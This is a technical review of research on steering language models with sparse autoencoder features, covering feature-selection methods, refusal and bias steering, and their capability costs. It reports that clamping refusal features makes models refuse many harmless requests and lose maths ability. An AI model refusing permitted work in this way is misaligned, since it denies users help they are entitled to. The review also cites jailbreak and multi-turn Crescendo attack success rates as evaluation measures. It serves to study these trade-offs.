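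The other problem is that an SAE's activities can't be negative. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so the vector should contain negative amounts of them. The encoder sets these amounts to zero. It can also activate a different feature that points roughly the opposite way. For example, one feature was strongly active only on the negative prompts, so steering should reduce it. The encoder gave it an activity of zero and made a second feature look important. The second feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the first's.

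Encoding the examples first and then subtracting avoids both problems. The SAE receives only real activations, and the differences $\delta_i$ can be negative. Mayne and colleagues proposed this order for future work but warned that it uses the SAE twice for each pair, which gives the SAE's errors more chances to affect the result.

### Mean difference over variance

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, call their method SDCV. They give each feature the score

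$$s_i = \frac{|\mu_i^+ - \mu_i^-|}{(\sigma_i^+)^2 + (\sigma_i^-)^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the feature's activity in each class. Dividing by the variances penalises features that differ only because of a few outliers.

The formula also gives higher scores to features with low activity. If all of a feature's activities are ten times smaller, the numerator is ten times smaller but the denominator is a hundred times smaller, so the score is ten times higher even though the feature separates the classes no better. Dividing by a standard deviation instead of a variance would avoid this.

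SDCV then multiplies the activities of the $k$ highest-scoring features by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100. It leaves the other features and the reconstruction error as they are, rebuilds the activations, and computes the difference of means. The result is

$$v' = v + (m - 1)\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i d_i.$$

SDCV multiplies the selected features by a large factor $m$ and adds them to the dense vector. The rest of the dense vector is kept, but it affects the final direction less as $m$ grows.

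Zhao and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 prompts for each of six concepts. They also applied it to vectors from linear probes. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of outputs that went in the desired direction.

| Concept | Linear probe | Linear probe with SDCV | Difference of means | Difference of means with SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
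| Corrigibility | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| Average | 9.7 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

SDCV did better in all twelve comparisons, but the gains over the difference of means are mostly small. With 50 prompts, each response is worth two points, so the gain on corrigibility comes from one response and each six-point gain comes from three. Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of $k$ and five of $m$, parameters the dense vector doesn't have, and in the main text they don't mention using separate prompts to choose among them. The best of many settings can easily be three responses ahead by luck. The 16-point gain on political speech is harder to explain by luck.

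Zhao and colleagues also found some support for filtering. When they amplified features outside the selected set, steering usually got worse, though it sometimes stayed about the same. However, $k$ ranged up to 50,000 of the SAE's 131,072 features, which is too many for a person to read through. The main comparison doesn't include prompting.

### Choosing features by how often they are active

Morise uses the probability that a feature is active at all, instead of its average activity. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_A$ in one dataset and $p_B$ in another, the difference between the datasets on that feature is

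$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average amount of information the feature gives about which dataset an example came from, if both datasets are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when the feature is always active in one dataset and never in the other. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 give about 0.15.

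The method uses Morise's encoder-based estimate of a vector's effects to look for a vector that brings the features' activity closer to that of the target dataset, rather than simply keeping the features with the highest divergence. The estimate predicts a change from normal activity, so it avoids the offset problem that Mayne and colleagues describe.

Adding an amount $\zeta$ of feature $j$'s decoder direction changes the total divergence by approximately

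$$e_j \zeta + \tfrac{1}{2} q_j \zeta^2.$$

When $q_j$ is positive, the best amount is $-e_j/q_j$, which lowers the divergence by $e_j^2/(2q_j)$. For example, if $e_j = -4$ and $q_j = 2$, the best amount is 2 and the divergence falls by 4. The method adds the feature with the largest predicted fall, recalculates the values for the rest, and repeats. A feature that duplicates one already chosen therefore scores low, whereas SDCV scores every feature separately. The method also skips features that would move the activity too far from that of general text.

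In Morise's test with seven kinds of question, the score is the share of 200 questions that a judge model assigned to the intended kind, at the best steering strength that kept the questions well formed. On the instruction-tuned 9B Gemma model, averaging over the seven kinds gives these results:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Morise's method | 0.865 | 0.946 |
| SDCV, reimplemented by Morise | 0.858 | 0.884 |
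| Prompt (no layer) | 0.820 | 0.820 |

At layer 20, the two selection rules scored almost the same. At layer 31, questions about the scope of a proposal accounted for about three quarters of Morise's method's lead over SDCV and about three quarters of its lead over the prompt, which scored only 0.255 on those questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, SDCV did better than Morise's method on scope questions (0.725 against 0.495). The prompt did much better than either on questions about causes, scoring 0.855 against 0.440 for Morise's method and 0.385 for SDCV.

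Morise used the same judge model to filter the examples for building the vectors and to grade the outputs. The vectors may therefore reflect how that model classifies each category, which is information the prompt did not contain. A more important problem for assessing the SAE's value is that the question task has no dense difference-of-means baseline, so the results can't show whether selecting features helped.

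A second test steered Llama away from harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It compared Morise's method with SDCV and with a simpler vector made from the largest positive and negative values of $\delta_i$, but again not with a dense vector. Morise's method scored highest overall, but there was little room to improve because average harmlessness scores were between 4.47 and 4.86 out of 5 in every condition, including without steering.

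Morise also read the texts that activated the ten most influential features in this test. Four features responded to dangerous content or to phrases that begin a refusal or an acceptance. The other six responded to general phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", which don't seem specific to safety.

### Adding neighbouring features

In their paper on neighbouring features, Liu and colleagues argue against scoring features separately and keeping the top $k$. They varied $k$ from 100 to 1,500 under four selection rules. As $k$ grew, steering generally improved quickly and then levelled off or got worse, so lower-ranked features often added nothing useful.

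They then built 32 sets, each with the 50 highest-ranked features and another 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100 features. Chance may explain this, because the best of 32 similar sets is likely to score above the original.

They attribute the poor rankings to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these may get low scores even though they steer well. They propose taking core features in rank order from a larger pool of high-ranking features and adding each one's nearest neighbours from the pool, measured by cosine similarity, until there are $k$ features in total. They multiply each neighbour's usual weight by its similarity to the closest core feature.

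This paper does include dense baselines. The table compares success rates, in percent, for the ordinary difference-of-means vector and for a version that selects features by their difference in mean activity, before and after adding neighbours. "Knowledge conflicts" are questions where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

| Model and task | No steering | Dense vector | Selected features | With neighbours |
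|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The selected features beat the dense vector on five of the six tasks, by up to 14.7 points. This result is better evidence for the hybrid than the SDCV results. Adding neighbours made less difference, especially on Gemma. On Gemma's knowledge conflicts, the dense vector beat all four selection rules, with or without neighbours.

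Discarding features may not explain all the gains, because these vectors also weight features differently. Liu and colleagues weight a feature by its mean activity in the class where it is more active, not by the difference between the classes. A feature with a mean of 5 in one class and 4 in the other gets a weight of 5, while in the dense vector its weight is 1. Keeping every feature would therefore not reproduce the dense vector.

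It is also unclear whether the selected features steer more precisely or just more strongly. On Llama's sentiment task, where their lead was largest, steering with them gave a fluency score of 3.98, against 4.37 with the dense vector and 4.43 without steering. A comparison at equal fluency would have settled this. The main comparison also has no prompting baseline.

Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered, using detoxification on Gemma. With features selected by mean difference, the success rate was 68.6% for the top $k$, 70.2% with neighbours and 67.0% when random features from the pool replaced the neighbours. Selecting ten times as many features lowered the success rate to 66.2%. These results favour including neighbours and selecting fewer features, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The main table gives 73.8% for the same top-$k$ method, model and task.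 A second table of such tests, also labelled as detoxification on Gemma, repeats the baseline figures for knowledge conflicts on Llama.

It is hard to tell from the feature labels why the method works. Of the five features with the largest mean differences on the detoxification task, one is labelled as anger and another as vulgar sexual language, but the other three are about creativity in art and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. For the relationships feature, the method added a neighbour about programming errors, with a similarity of 0.441. The anger feature's neighbours, including one for profanity, were more relevant, but their similarities were only about 0.2. Because the method weights neighbours by similarity, it gives the relevant ones less weight than the apparently irrelevant ones.

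### A direct test of sparsity

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of sparsity, because a dense vector doesn't involve an autoencoder. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, came closer by training the same autoencoder separately with an L1 and an L2 penalty. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the activities and tends to push small ones to exactly zero. The L2 penalty sums their squares, which shrinks the large ones most and usually leaves many small values in place.

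They intervened on attention queries instead of the residual stream. A query is a list of numbers that determines which other tokens a token takes information from. They trained a separate small autoencoder, with 256 or 512 features, for each attention head, which is one of the units that do this in parallel.

For each class $k$, they computed a prototype $c_k$, the mean feature activities on examples of that class. To steer a response, they start from its own feature activities $z$ and repeatedly adjust them to increase

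$$\log P_T = \log \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - c_T \rVert^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert z - c_k \rVert^2)},$$

where $T$ is the target class. The gradient shows how this relates to a difference of means:

$$\nabla_z \log P_T = 2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P_k c_k\Big).$$

With two classes, this equals $2(1 - P_T)(c_T - c_{\text{other}})$. Every step then goes along the difference between the two class means, and the steps get smaller as $z$ approaches the target. With more classes, the direction also depends on the current $z$.

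The test of sparsity steered three models towards short, safe or long paths through a grid. Drift was the change in distance to the prototypes of the other classes, as a fraction of the starting distance. The L2 version drifted more than the L1 version in all 18 comparisons. It drifted 1.18 to 2.47 times as much at the penalty strength used for the main results, and 2.3 to 4.9 times as much at ten times that strength. In the most extreme case, drift was 0.116 with L2 and 0.024 with L1.

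The result is consistent, but it concerns distances inside the autoencoders, not the text the models wrote. The two penalties produce different feature spaces, so a given change in distance may not mean the same thing in both. Some drift is also desirable, since a path that becomes shorter should move away from the prototype for long paths.

The benefit to the outputs is much smaller. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas ran the same optimisation directly on the dense queries, without an autoencoder. The sparse version had a higher success rate for every combination of the three models and three kinds of path, but never by more than 1.5 percentage points. On one model, the sparse version succeeded for 55.5% of short paths, 15.2% of safe paths and 8.4% of long paths, compared with 54.0%, 14.8% and 7.8% for the dense version.

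They also steered feedback on C++ code towards six levels of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. They scored the feedback with AxBench's three marks.

| Target level | Dense difference of means (CAA) | Fixed dense query vector | Optimised dense queries | Optimised sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 0.503 | 0.153 | 0.237 | 0.349 |
| Understand | 0.752 | 0.817 | 0.907 | 0.950 |
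| Apply | 0.229 | 0.640 | 0.676 | 0.701 |
| Analyze | 1.346 | 1.372 | 1.379 | 1.381 |
| Evaluate | 1.364 | 1.375 | 1.389 | 1.399 |
| Create | 0.448 | 0.756 | 0.697 | 0.764 |

For "Understand", sparse features scored 0.950, optimised dense queries 0.907 and CAA 0.752. Most of the lead over CAA therefore comes from optimising the edit for each response and working on queries instead of the residual stream, rather than from sparsity. CAA did best on "Remember". The scores aren't comparable with those on AxBench itself, because they use the harmonic mean of average marks, the more lenient method that Arad and colleagues also describe.

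In a separate check, two judge models classified each piece of feedback by level. A fixed vector built from differences in mean feature activity, with no feature selection, hit the target level 17.1% and 17.3% of the time, and a fixed dense query vector did so 16.5% and 16.7% of the time. The algebra implies a near-tie when the vector keeps every feature, but guessing among six levels would also give 16.7%, so neither vector had much effect. The optimised sparse features reached 25.4% and 27.1%, and CAA reached 22.2% and 25.0%.

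The tasks were narrow, with grids of at most 10 by 10 in the main test and feedback on ten basic programming topics. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas fine-tuned the models on each task, then trained the autoencoders on the fine-tuned models. The main grid results include only one prompting baseline, a set of worked examples, which did worse than most of the steering methods. They also tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but reported results there only for the dense version of their method.

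## The capability cost of steering refusal and social-bias features

Few of the experiments so far checked whether a steered model could still do unrelated tasks, but two studies from late 2024 did. In one, researchers made a small Microsoft model refuse harmful requests more often. In the other, Anthropic tried to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Finding a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

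In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini. They placed it after the sixth layer, where its training loss was far lower than at other layers. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

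They tested these candidates by clamping features to 12 and counting refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a benchmark that includes requests disguised to trick a model into complying or refusing. Feature 22373 raised refusals of harmful requests most strongly and consistently. Unlike in AxBench, they chose the feature by its effect on the output.

In their main tests, O'Brien and colleagues clamped this feature to 10 and to 12. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error, so the losses below come from the clamping itself. They also tested a system prompt that advises the model to consider safety before responding, and attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on that prompt.

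### What the extra refusals cost

The table gives percentages. XSTest contains simple requests, some of which sound alarming but are harmless, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Crescendo is an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns, and its column shows how often the attack succeeded. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful refused, Wild Guard | Harmful refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, Wild Guard | Harmless refused, XSTest | Crescendo success | MMLU | GSM8K |
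|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 90.5 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 96.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 98.5 | 56.4 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

On Wild Guard, clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of harmful requests by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. Raising the clamp value to 12 added another 5 points for harmful requests but 28 for harmless ones. At 12, the model refused more than two thirds of the harmless requests.

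Steering with a refusal feature made the model worse at maths and factual questions, in addition to the over-refusal that might be expected. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the lower scores came from wrong answers. Accuracy on MMLU fell in every subject category, and the steered model chose option C much more often than any other. At the stronger clamp it scored 36.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. TruthfulQA fell less, from 65.0% to 60.1% at the weaker clamp and 53.8% at the stronger one.

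O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, to test whether steering with safety features harms capability more than steering with other features. The philosophy feature was active in the same Molotov refusal. Amplifying it made the model bring up philosophy in answers to unrelated questions, and accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the damage is a general limitation of feature steering and isn't specific to safety features.

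That conclusion rests mainly on two features from one small SAE at an early layer. Arad and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 suggest that the first half of a model contains few good steering features. If the same holds for Phi-3 Mini, the sixth layer was a poor place to look for a feature that controls refusal without side effects, even if the SAE reconstructed that layer's activations well.

### Refusal features in other models

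O'Brien and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with a clamp of 2.5. Refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and refusals of harmless ones from 3.1% to 11.9%. This trade-off was much better than on Phi-3 Mini, but general performance still dropped a lot, with MMLU falling from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. The paper also reports that refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 8.0% to 60.65%, but its unrounded GSM8K score is also 60.65%, so one of the two may be a copying error.

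*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar search to two Qwen3 models. It also starts from a single refusal, this time of a hacking request, and adds the chosen feature's decoder direction at a middle or late layer.

| Model and benchmark | Harmful refused, before and after | Harmless refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | 4.4% → 9.6% |
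| Qwen3 1.7B, Wild Guard | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, Wild Guard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% |

On the 1.7B model, XSTest refusals rose about three times as much for harmful requests as for harmless ones. On the 4B model, harmless refusals rose more than harmful ones on both benchmarks. The experimenters wanted the model to refuse every request, so they had no reason to tune the steering strength to spare harmless ones. They detected refusals by searching for fixed phrases and reported no general benchmark results for the steered models.

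### Social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, which came from the same SAE work as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy stayed fairly close to normal for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

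Anthropic calls this range the "sweet spot". Surprisingly, features as different as ageism and Asian food share it. But the measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They acknowledge that this makes subtle effects hard to detect, so small capability losses within the range may have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic measured social bias with BBQ, a question set covering nine kinds of bias, including age, disability and religion. Steering with a feature for multiple perspectives gave the best result. At a factor of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with no clear loss of accuracy on BBQ. (Anthropic does not specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points.) A feature for neutrality and impartiality also tended to lower bias in all nine categories, but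 it slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ.

These two features had the effects their labels suggest, with little measured loss of capability. The feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" did not have the effect its label suggests. As its steering factor rose from −5 to 5, the gender bias score increased by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age.

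An example in the study's appendix suggests how strengthening a model's awareness of bias can make its output more biased. The researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, its suggestions used both "he" and "she" for the nurse. At a steering factor of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it digressed to the number of men in elementary teaching. The feature's label correctly names the topic but doesn't indicate that reducing gender bias would have required turning the feature down.

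The mismatch was larger on political questions. Over the same range, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed it by only 3.9 points.

### Prompts have side effects too

Anthropic also tried prompts on the political questions. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) wrote five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and measured each set's effect on both topics.

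| Change | Effect on its own topic | Effect on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | 50 points | 21.6 points |
| Prompt, from generally for to generally against abortion rights | 70.2 points | 35.2 points |
| Prompt, from generally for immigration to cautious about it | 47.6 points | 22.3 points |

In each row, the side effect is between 43% and 50% of the intended effect. By this rough measure, the feature was about as specific as the prompts. The third row is the closest to a comparison at equal intended effect, and its two side effects are almost identical.

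The effects of prompts were also sometimes hard to predict. A prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights led to anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time, versus 16.3% for a milder version. The model also gave fewer anti-abortion answers when told to be strongly against abortion than when told to be generally against it.

Part of the spillover may come from the training data rather than from a fault in either method. People's views on abortion and immigration are correlated, and a model trained on their writing may have learned the correlation. If so, steering one view will tend to move the other, whatever the method. The appendix makes this comparison only for political answers. It doesn't report BBQ scores under prompting or include a difference-of-means vector.

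### Comparing costs at equal effect

Steering the Phi-3 feature strongly enough to be useful also changed other behavior. But on AxBench, instruction following fell as steering strength increased for every activation-based method, so these side effects alone are not a reason to rank features below vectors or prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal effect, but a few of their results happen to be close. Attention steering and the feature clamped to 10 refused almost the same share of harmful Wild Guard requests (91.6% and 90.7%), with similar losses on MMLU and GSM8K. The feature was more precise, refusing 40.6% of harmless requests compared with 56.4% for attention steering.

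The system prompt and the feature performed most similarly on Crescendo, where attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with the prompt and 32.6% with the feature clamped to 12. The prompt barely changed MMLU and GSM8K scores, while the feature cut GSM8K accuracy by more than half.

Even this match overstates how well the feature works, because one of Crescendo's five topics is making a Molotov cocktail, the request used to find the feature. On that topic the prompt didn't help, and attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time, compared with 45.5% with the feature. Averaged over the other four topics, attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time with the prompt and 29.4% with the feature.

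The safety prompt caused more over-refusal than the feature did at either setting, making the model refuse 55.2% of harmless requests on XSTest. The model also failed to refuse more than 30% of harmful Wild Guard requests with the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one safety prompt, and a firmer one might have led the model to refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The results suggest that prompting reduces general ability much less than steering the feature does, but they don't settle which method better separates harmful from harmless requests.

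### Refusal features against a dense direction

O'Brien and colleagues had no difference-of-means baseline. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, include one for the instruction-tuned 9B Gemma 2 model. They raised refusal either by adding a difference-of-means refusal direction, which can also lower refusal, or by boosting the SAE features whose decoder directions were most similar to that direction. The experiment therefore tests whether splitting a known direction into features makes steering cleaner, rather than whether an SAE can find a better direction by itself.

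Luo and colleagues report harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, at five sizes of edit. They compare the two methods at a target of at most 30%, but even the smallest edit with SAE features brought compliance well below that, to 17.3%. The dense edit that reached 18.1% is a closer match for that result.

| Gemma 2 9B | Size of edit relative to the activation | Harmful compliance | GSM8K | MMLU |
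|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 90.8% | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| Dense direction | 0.42 | 18.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| SAE features | 0.24 | 17.3% | 51.3% | 63.3% |

When the two methods reduced harmful compliance by nearly the same amount, the SAE features lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.7 points and the dense direction lowered it by 2.3, even though the SAE edit was smaller. At the largest edit size tested, the SAE features brought harmful compliance down to 0.4% and GSM8K accuracy down to 4.1%, while the dense direction brought harmful compliance down to 14.2% and left GSM8K accuracy at 67.7%. The text remained coherent with both methods, so a fluency check alone would have missed the difference in GSM8K accuracy.

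This is the most direct evidence so far that refusal features can be less precise than a dense vector, but it comes from one model and one way of choosing features. Luo and colleagues don't say whether, for this test, they added the dense direction at a single layer or throughout the model, as they did for their standard baseline. That choice alone reversed the ranking of the two methods elsewhere in the paper. They also don't report over-refusal for this test, and a method that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful compliance.

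Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measure over-refusal with both dense and SAE-based vectors. They built dense directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining hate speech, unqualified advice or requests beyond the model's abilities. They also built an SAE-based vector for each kind by averaging the decoder directions of ten features that were active more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered.

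They tested the vectors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. At the strengths they report, most vectors made the model refuse nearly every prompt. For six of the 11 kinds, Gemma 2 9B refused the same share of harmful prompts with the dense vector as with the SAE vector. For four of those six, the share of harmless prompts it refused was 3 to 9 percentage points lower with the SAE vector. For the other two, it refused every harmless prompt with either vector.

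This slightly favours the features, but a weaker dense vector might have refused just as many harmful prompts with less over-refusal. On Llama, the SAE vectors did worse, handling 44% of prompts correctly on average compared with 50% for the dense vectors. One vector for refusing to assist with crime made the model refuse 59% of harmful prompts and 98% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that all these directions act like a single control for how often the model refuses, while also affecting how it words the refusal. Neither kind of vector made the model better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

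Few experiments compare a refusal feature with other methods at equal effect, and none of those above tests a feature, a dense vector and a safety prompt together.

### A case for combining features

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier SAE methods fail because they use one set of features for two jobs. Strengthening a refusal feature may make refusal more likely but leave the features that support the harmful answer active. Strengthening it further can then make the text incoherent instead of producing a refusal.

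Ding and colleagues first let the unsteered model begin its answer, then find the features that contribute most to that beginning and set them to zero for the whole steered response. They also boost a fixed set of refusal features, but only for the first few tokens. To pick this set, they take each feature's mean activity on refusals and subtract the higher of its mean activity on ordinary answers and its mean activity on harmful ones. The subtraction is meant to exclude features that the model needs for writing in general, which O'Brien and colleagues' search did not explicitly exclude.

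Ding and colleagues report that their method produced more refusals and fewer harmful responses than existing SAE methods on two small Qwen3.5 base models. The models also reportedly kept most of their performance on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA, another set of difficult academic questions. If this holds up, the losses on Phi-3 Mini reflect a crude use of features as well as a limitation of the features. But the claimed advantage is over other SAE methods, so it is not evidence that features steer better than a dense direction or a prompt.

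### Predicting side effects before steering

Benchmarking every candidate feature takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict a feature's side effects before steering with it. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan tests such predictions on 300 features from each of four models.

Duan measures two properties of a feature. To find them, he adds its decoder direction at the last token of many texts and records how the scores of all possible next tokens change. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes for text $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average over $n$ texts, the feature's stability is

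$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|.$$

A stability of 1 means that steering always shifts the scores along the same line. The other property is collateral spread, the average number of features in a later layer's SAE that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of $\Delta_i$. Dividing by the size prevents a feature from having a low spread just because it has little effect.

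The predictions use only information available before steering, including how crowded the feature's neighbourhood in the dictionary is, how often the feature is active, which other features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its decoder direction affects token scores directly. Duan fits a linear model to these measures and checks its predictions on features left out of the fit. In this test, he measures stability with a version of $S$ that omits the absolute value, so it also penalises effects that point in opposite directions. He measures collateral spread with the plain count of disturbed features.

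A second test ranks unseen features by predicted cleanness and steers with the top and bottom groups on new texts. An asterisk marks differences that were significant before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Rank correlation, stability | Rank correlation, disturbed features | Stability, top and bottom group | Collateral spread, top and bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.610, 0.538* | 3.486, 4.010* |
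| Pythia 70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | 0.879, 0.803* | 0.682, 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.433, 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.209, 0.281* |

The correlations are high enough to help choose among candidate features. On Llama, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy, but on Gemma the difference was only 4%. The top group on Llama still had a stability of only 0.220, so even the features chosen as clean pushed next-token scores in quite different directions from one text to another.

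No single measure was the best predictor of disturbance everywhere. In GPT-2, the best predictor was crowding, and features in dense neighbourhoods disturbed more of the others. The refusal features that Khan and colleagues found easiest to steer with also tended to be in dense neighbourhoods, so this result adds to the concern that they may have more side effects.

Duan's measure of harm is also not directly comparable to the losses on Phi-3 Mini. It counts changes inside the model after a small edit to one token of encyclopedia text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature strongly enough to change whole answers. A feature with low collateral spread could still ruin a model's arithmetic if the few features it disturbs are ones arithmetic depends on.

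## Intervening only where a feature is active

Clamping the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini made the model worse at maths questions that had nothing to do with refusal. An SAE offers a way to limit such damage, because its encoder computes how active each feature is on every token, so one can intervene only on tokens where the feature is active. A constant vector has no encoder and is applied to every token. This difference is probably the best mechanical reason to expect SAE features to steer more precisely than constant vectors.

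### A ten-token example

Suppose someone wants a model to stop using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. A feature for regular expressions is active on two of the ten tokens below. Its decoder direction has length 1, and the last three rows show how far each method moves the activation along that direction.

| | Use | re | . | match | to | check | the | email | address | . |
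|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activity | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant vector | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Clamp to −5 everywhere | −5 | −9 | −5 | −11 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Clamp to −5 where active | 0 | −9 | 0 | −11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the two tokens where the feature is active, all three methods move the activation by an average of 10 per token. On the other eight, the constant vector moves it by a total of 80, ordinary clamping by 40, and the conditional clamp by 0. The conditional clamp avoids this movement because it has an extra rule about when to clamp, often called a gate.

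Even in this example, the gate has limits. The feature becomes active on "re" only after the model has written it, so the edit can only influence what comes next. Preventing a regular expression altogether requires a feature that becomes active earlier. The edit can also affect later tokens where the feature is inactive, because they take information from earlier ones.

Intervening only where a feature is active also suits removing a concept better than adding one. Making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, requires steering at tokens where the bridge feature is inactive. The method depends on how well the feature detects the concept, and on AxBench, features chosen by their labels often detected their concepts poorly.

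### Keeping regular expressions out of generated tests

Benchify, a software company, used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find bugs, and it didn't want regular expressions in the tests. Adam Karvonen and colleagues at Tilde Research used SAE features to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. Marks wrote in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that, if the result holds, this is the first known application of SAEs to a problem that arose in practice.

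Benchify had already tried and abandoned better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. The instructions were long, and changing the prompt to fix the regular expressions made the model break other instructions. The researchers also compared the SAE features with directions from supervised probes, trained on datasets they had put together. Marks reports that the features did better than these baselines and had fewer side effects.

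The steering code reads the chosen features and moves the activation along their decoder directions by a corresponding amount. Reading one feature takes a single dot product, so the code doesn't have to run the whole SAE.

Marks was surprised that the features gave finer control than prompts, and guessed that larger models would follow the instructions without help. He also doubted the comparison with probes. He thought good examples of regular expressions were "tricky and annoying" to collect rather than fundamentally hard to get, and saw about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their dataset.

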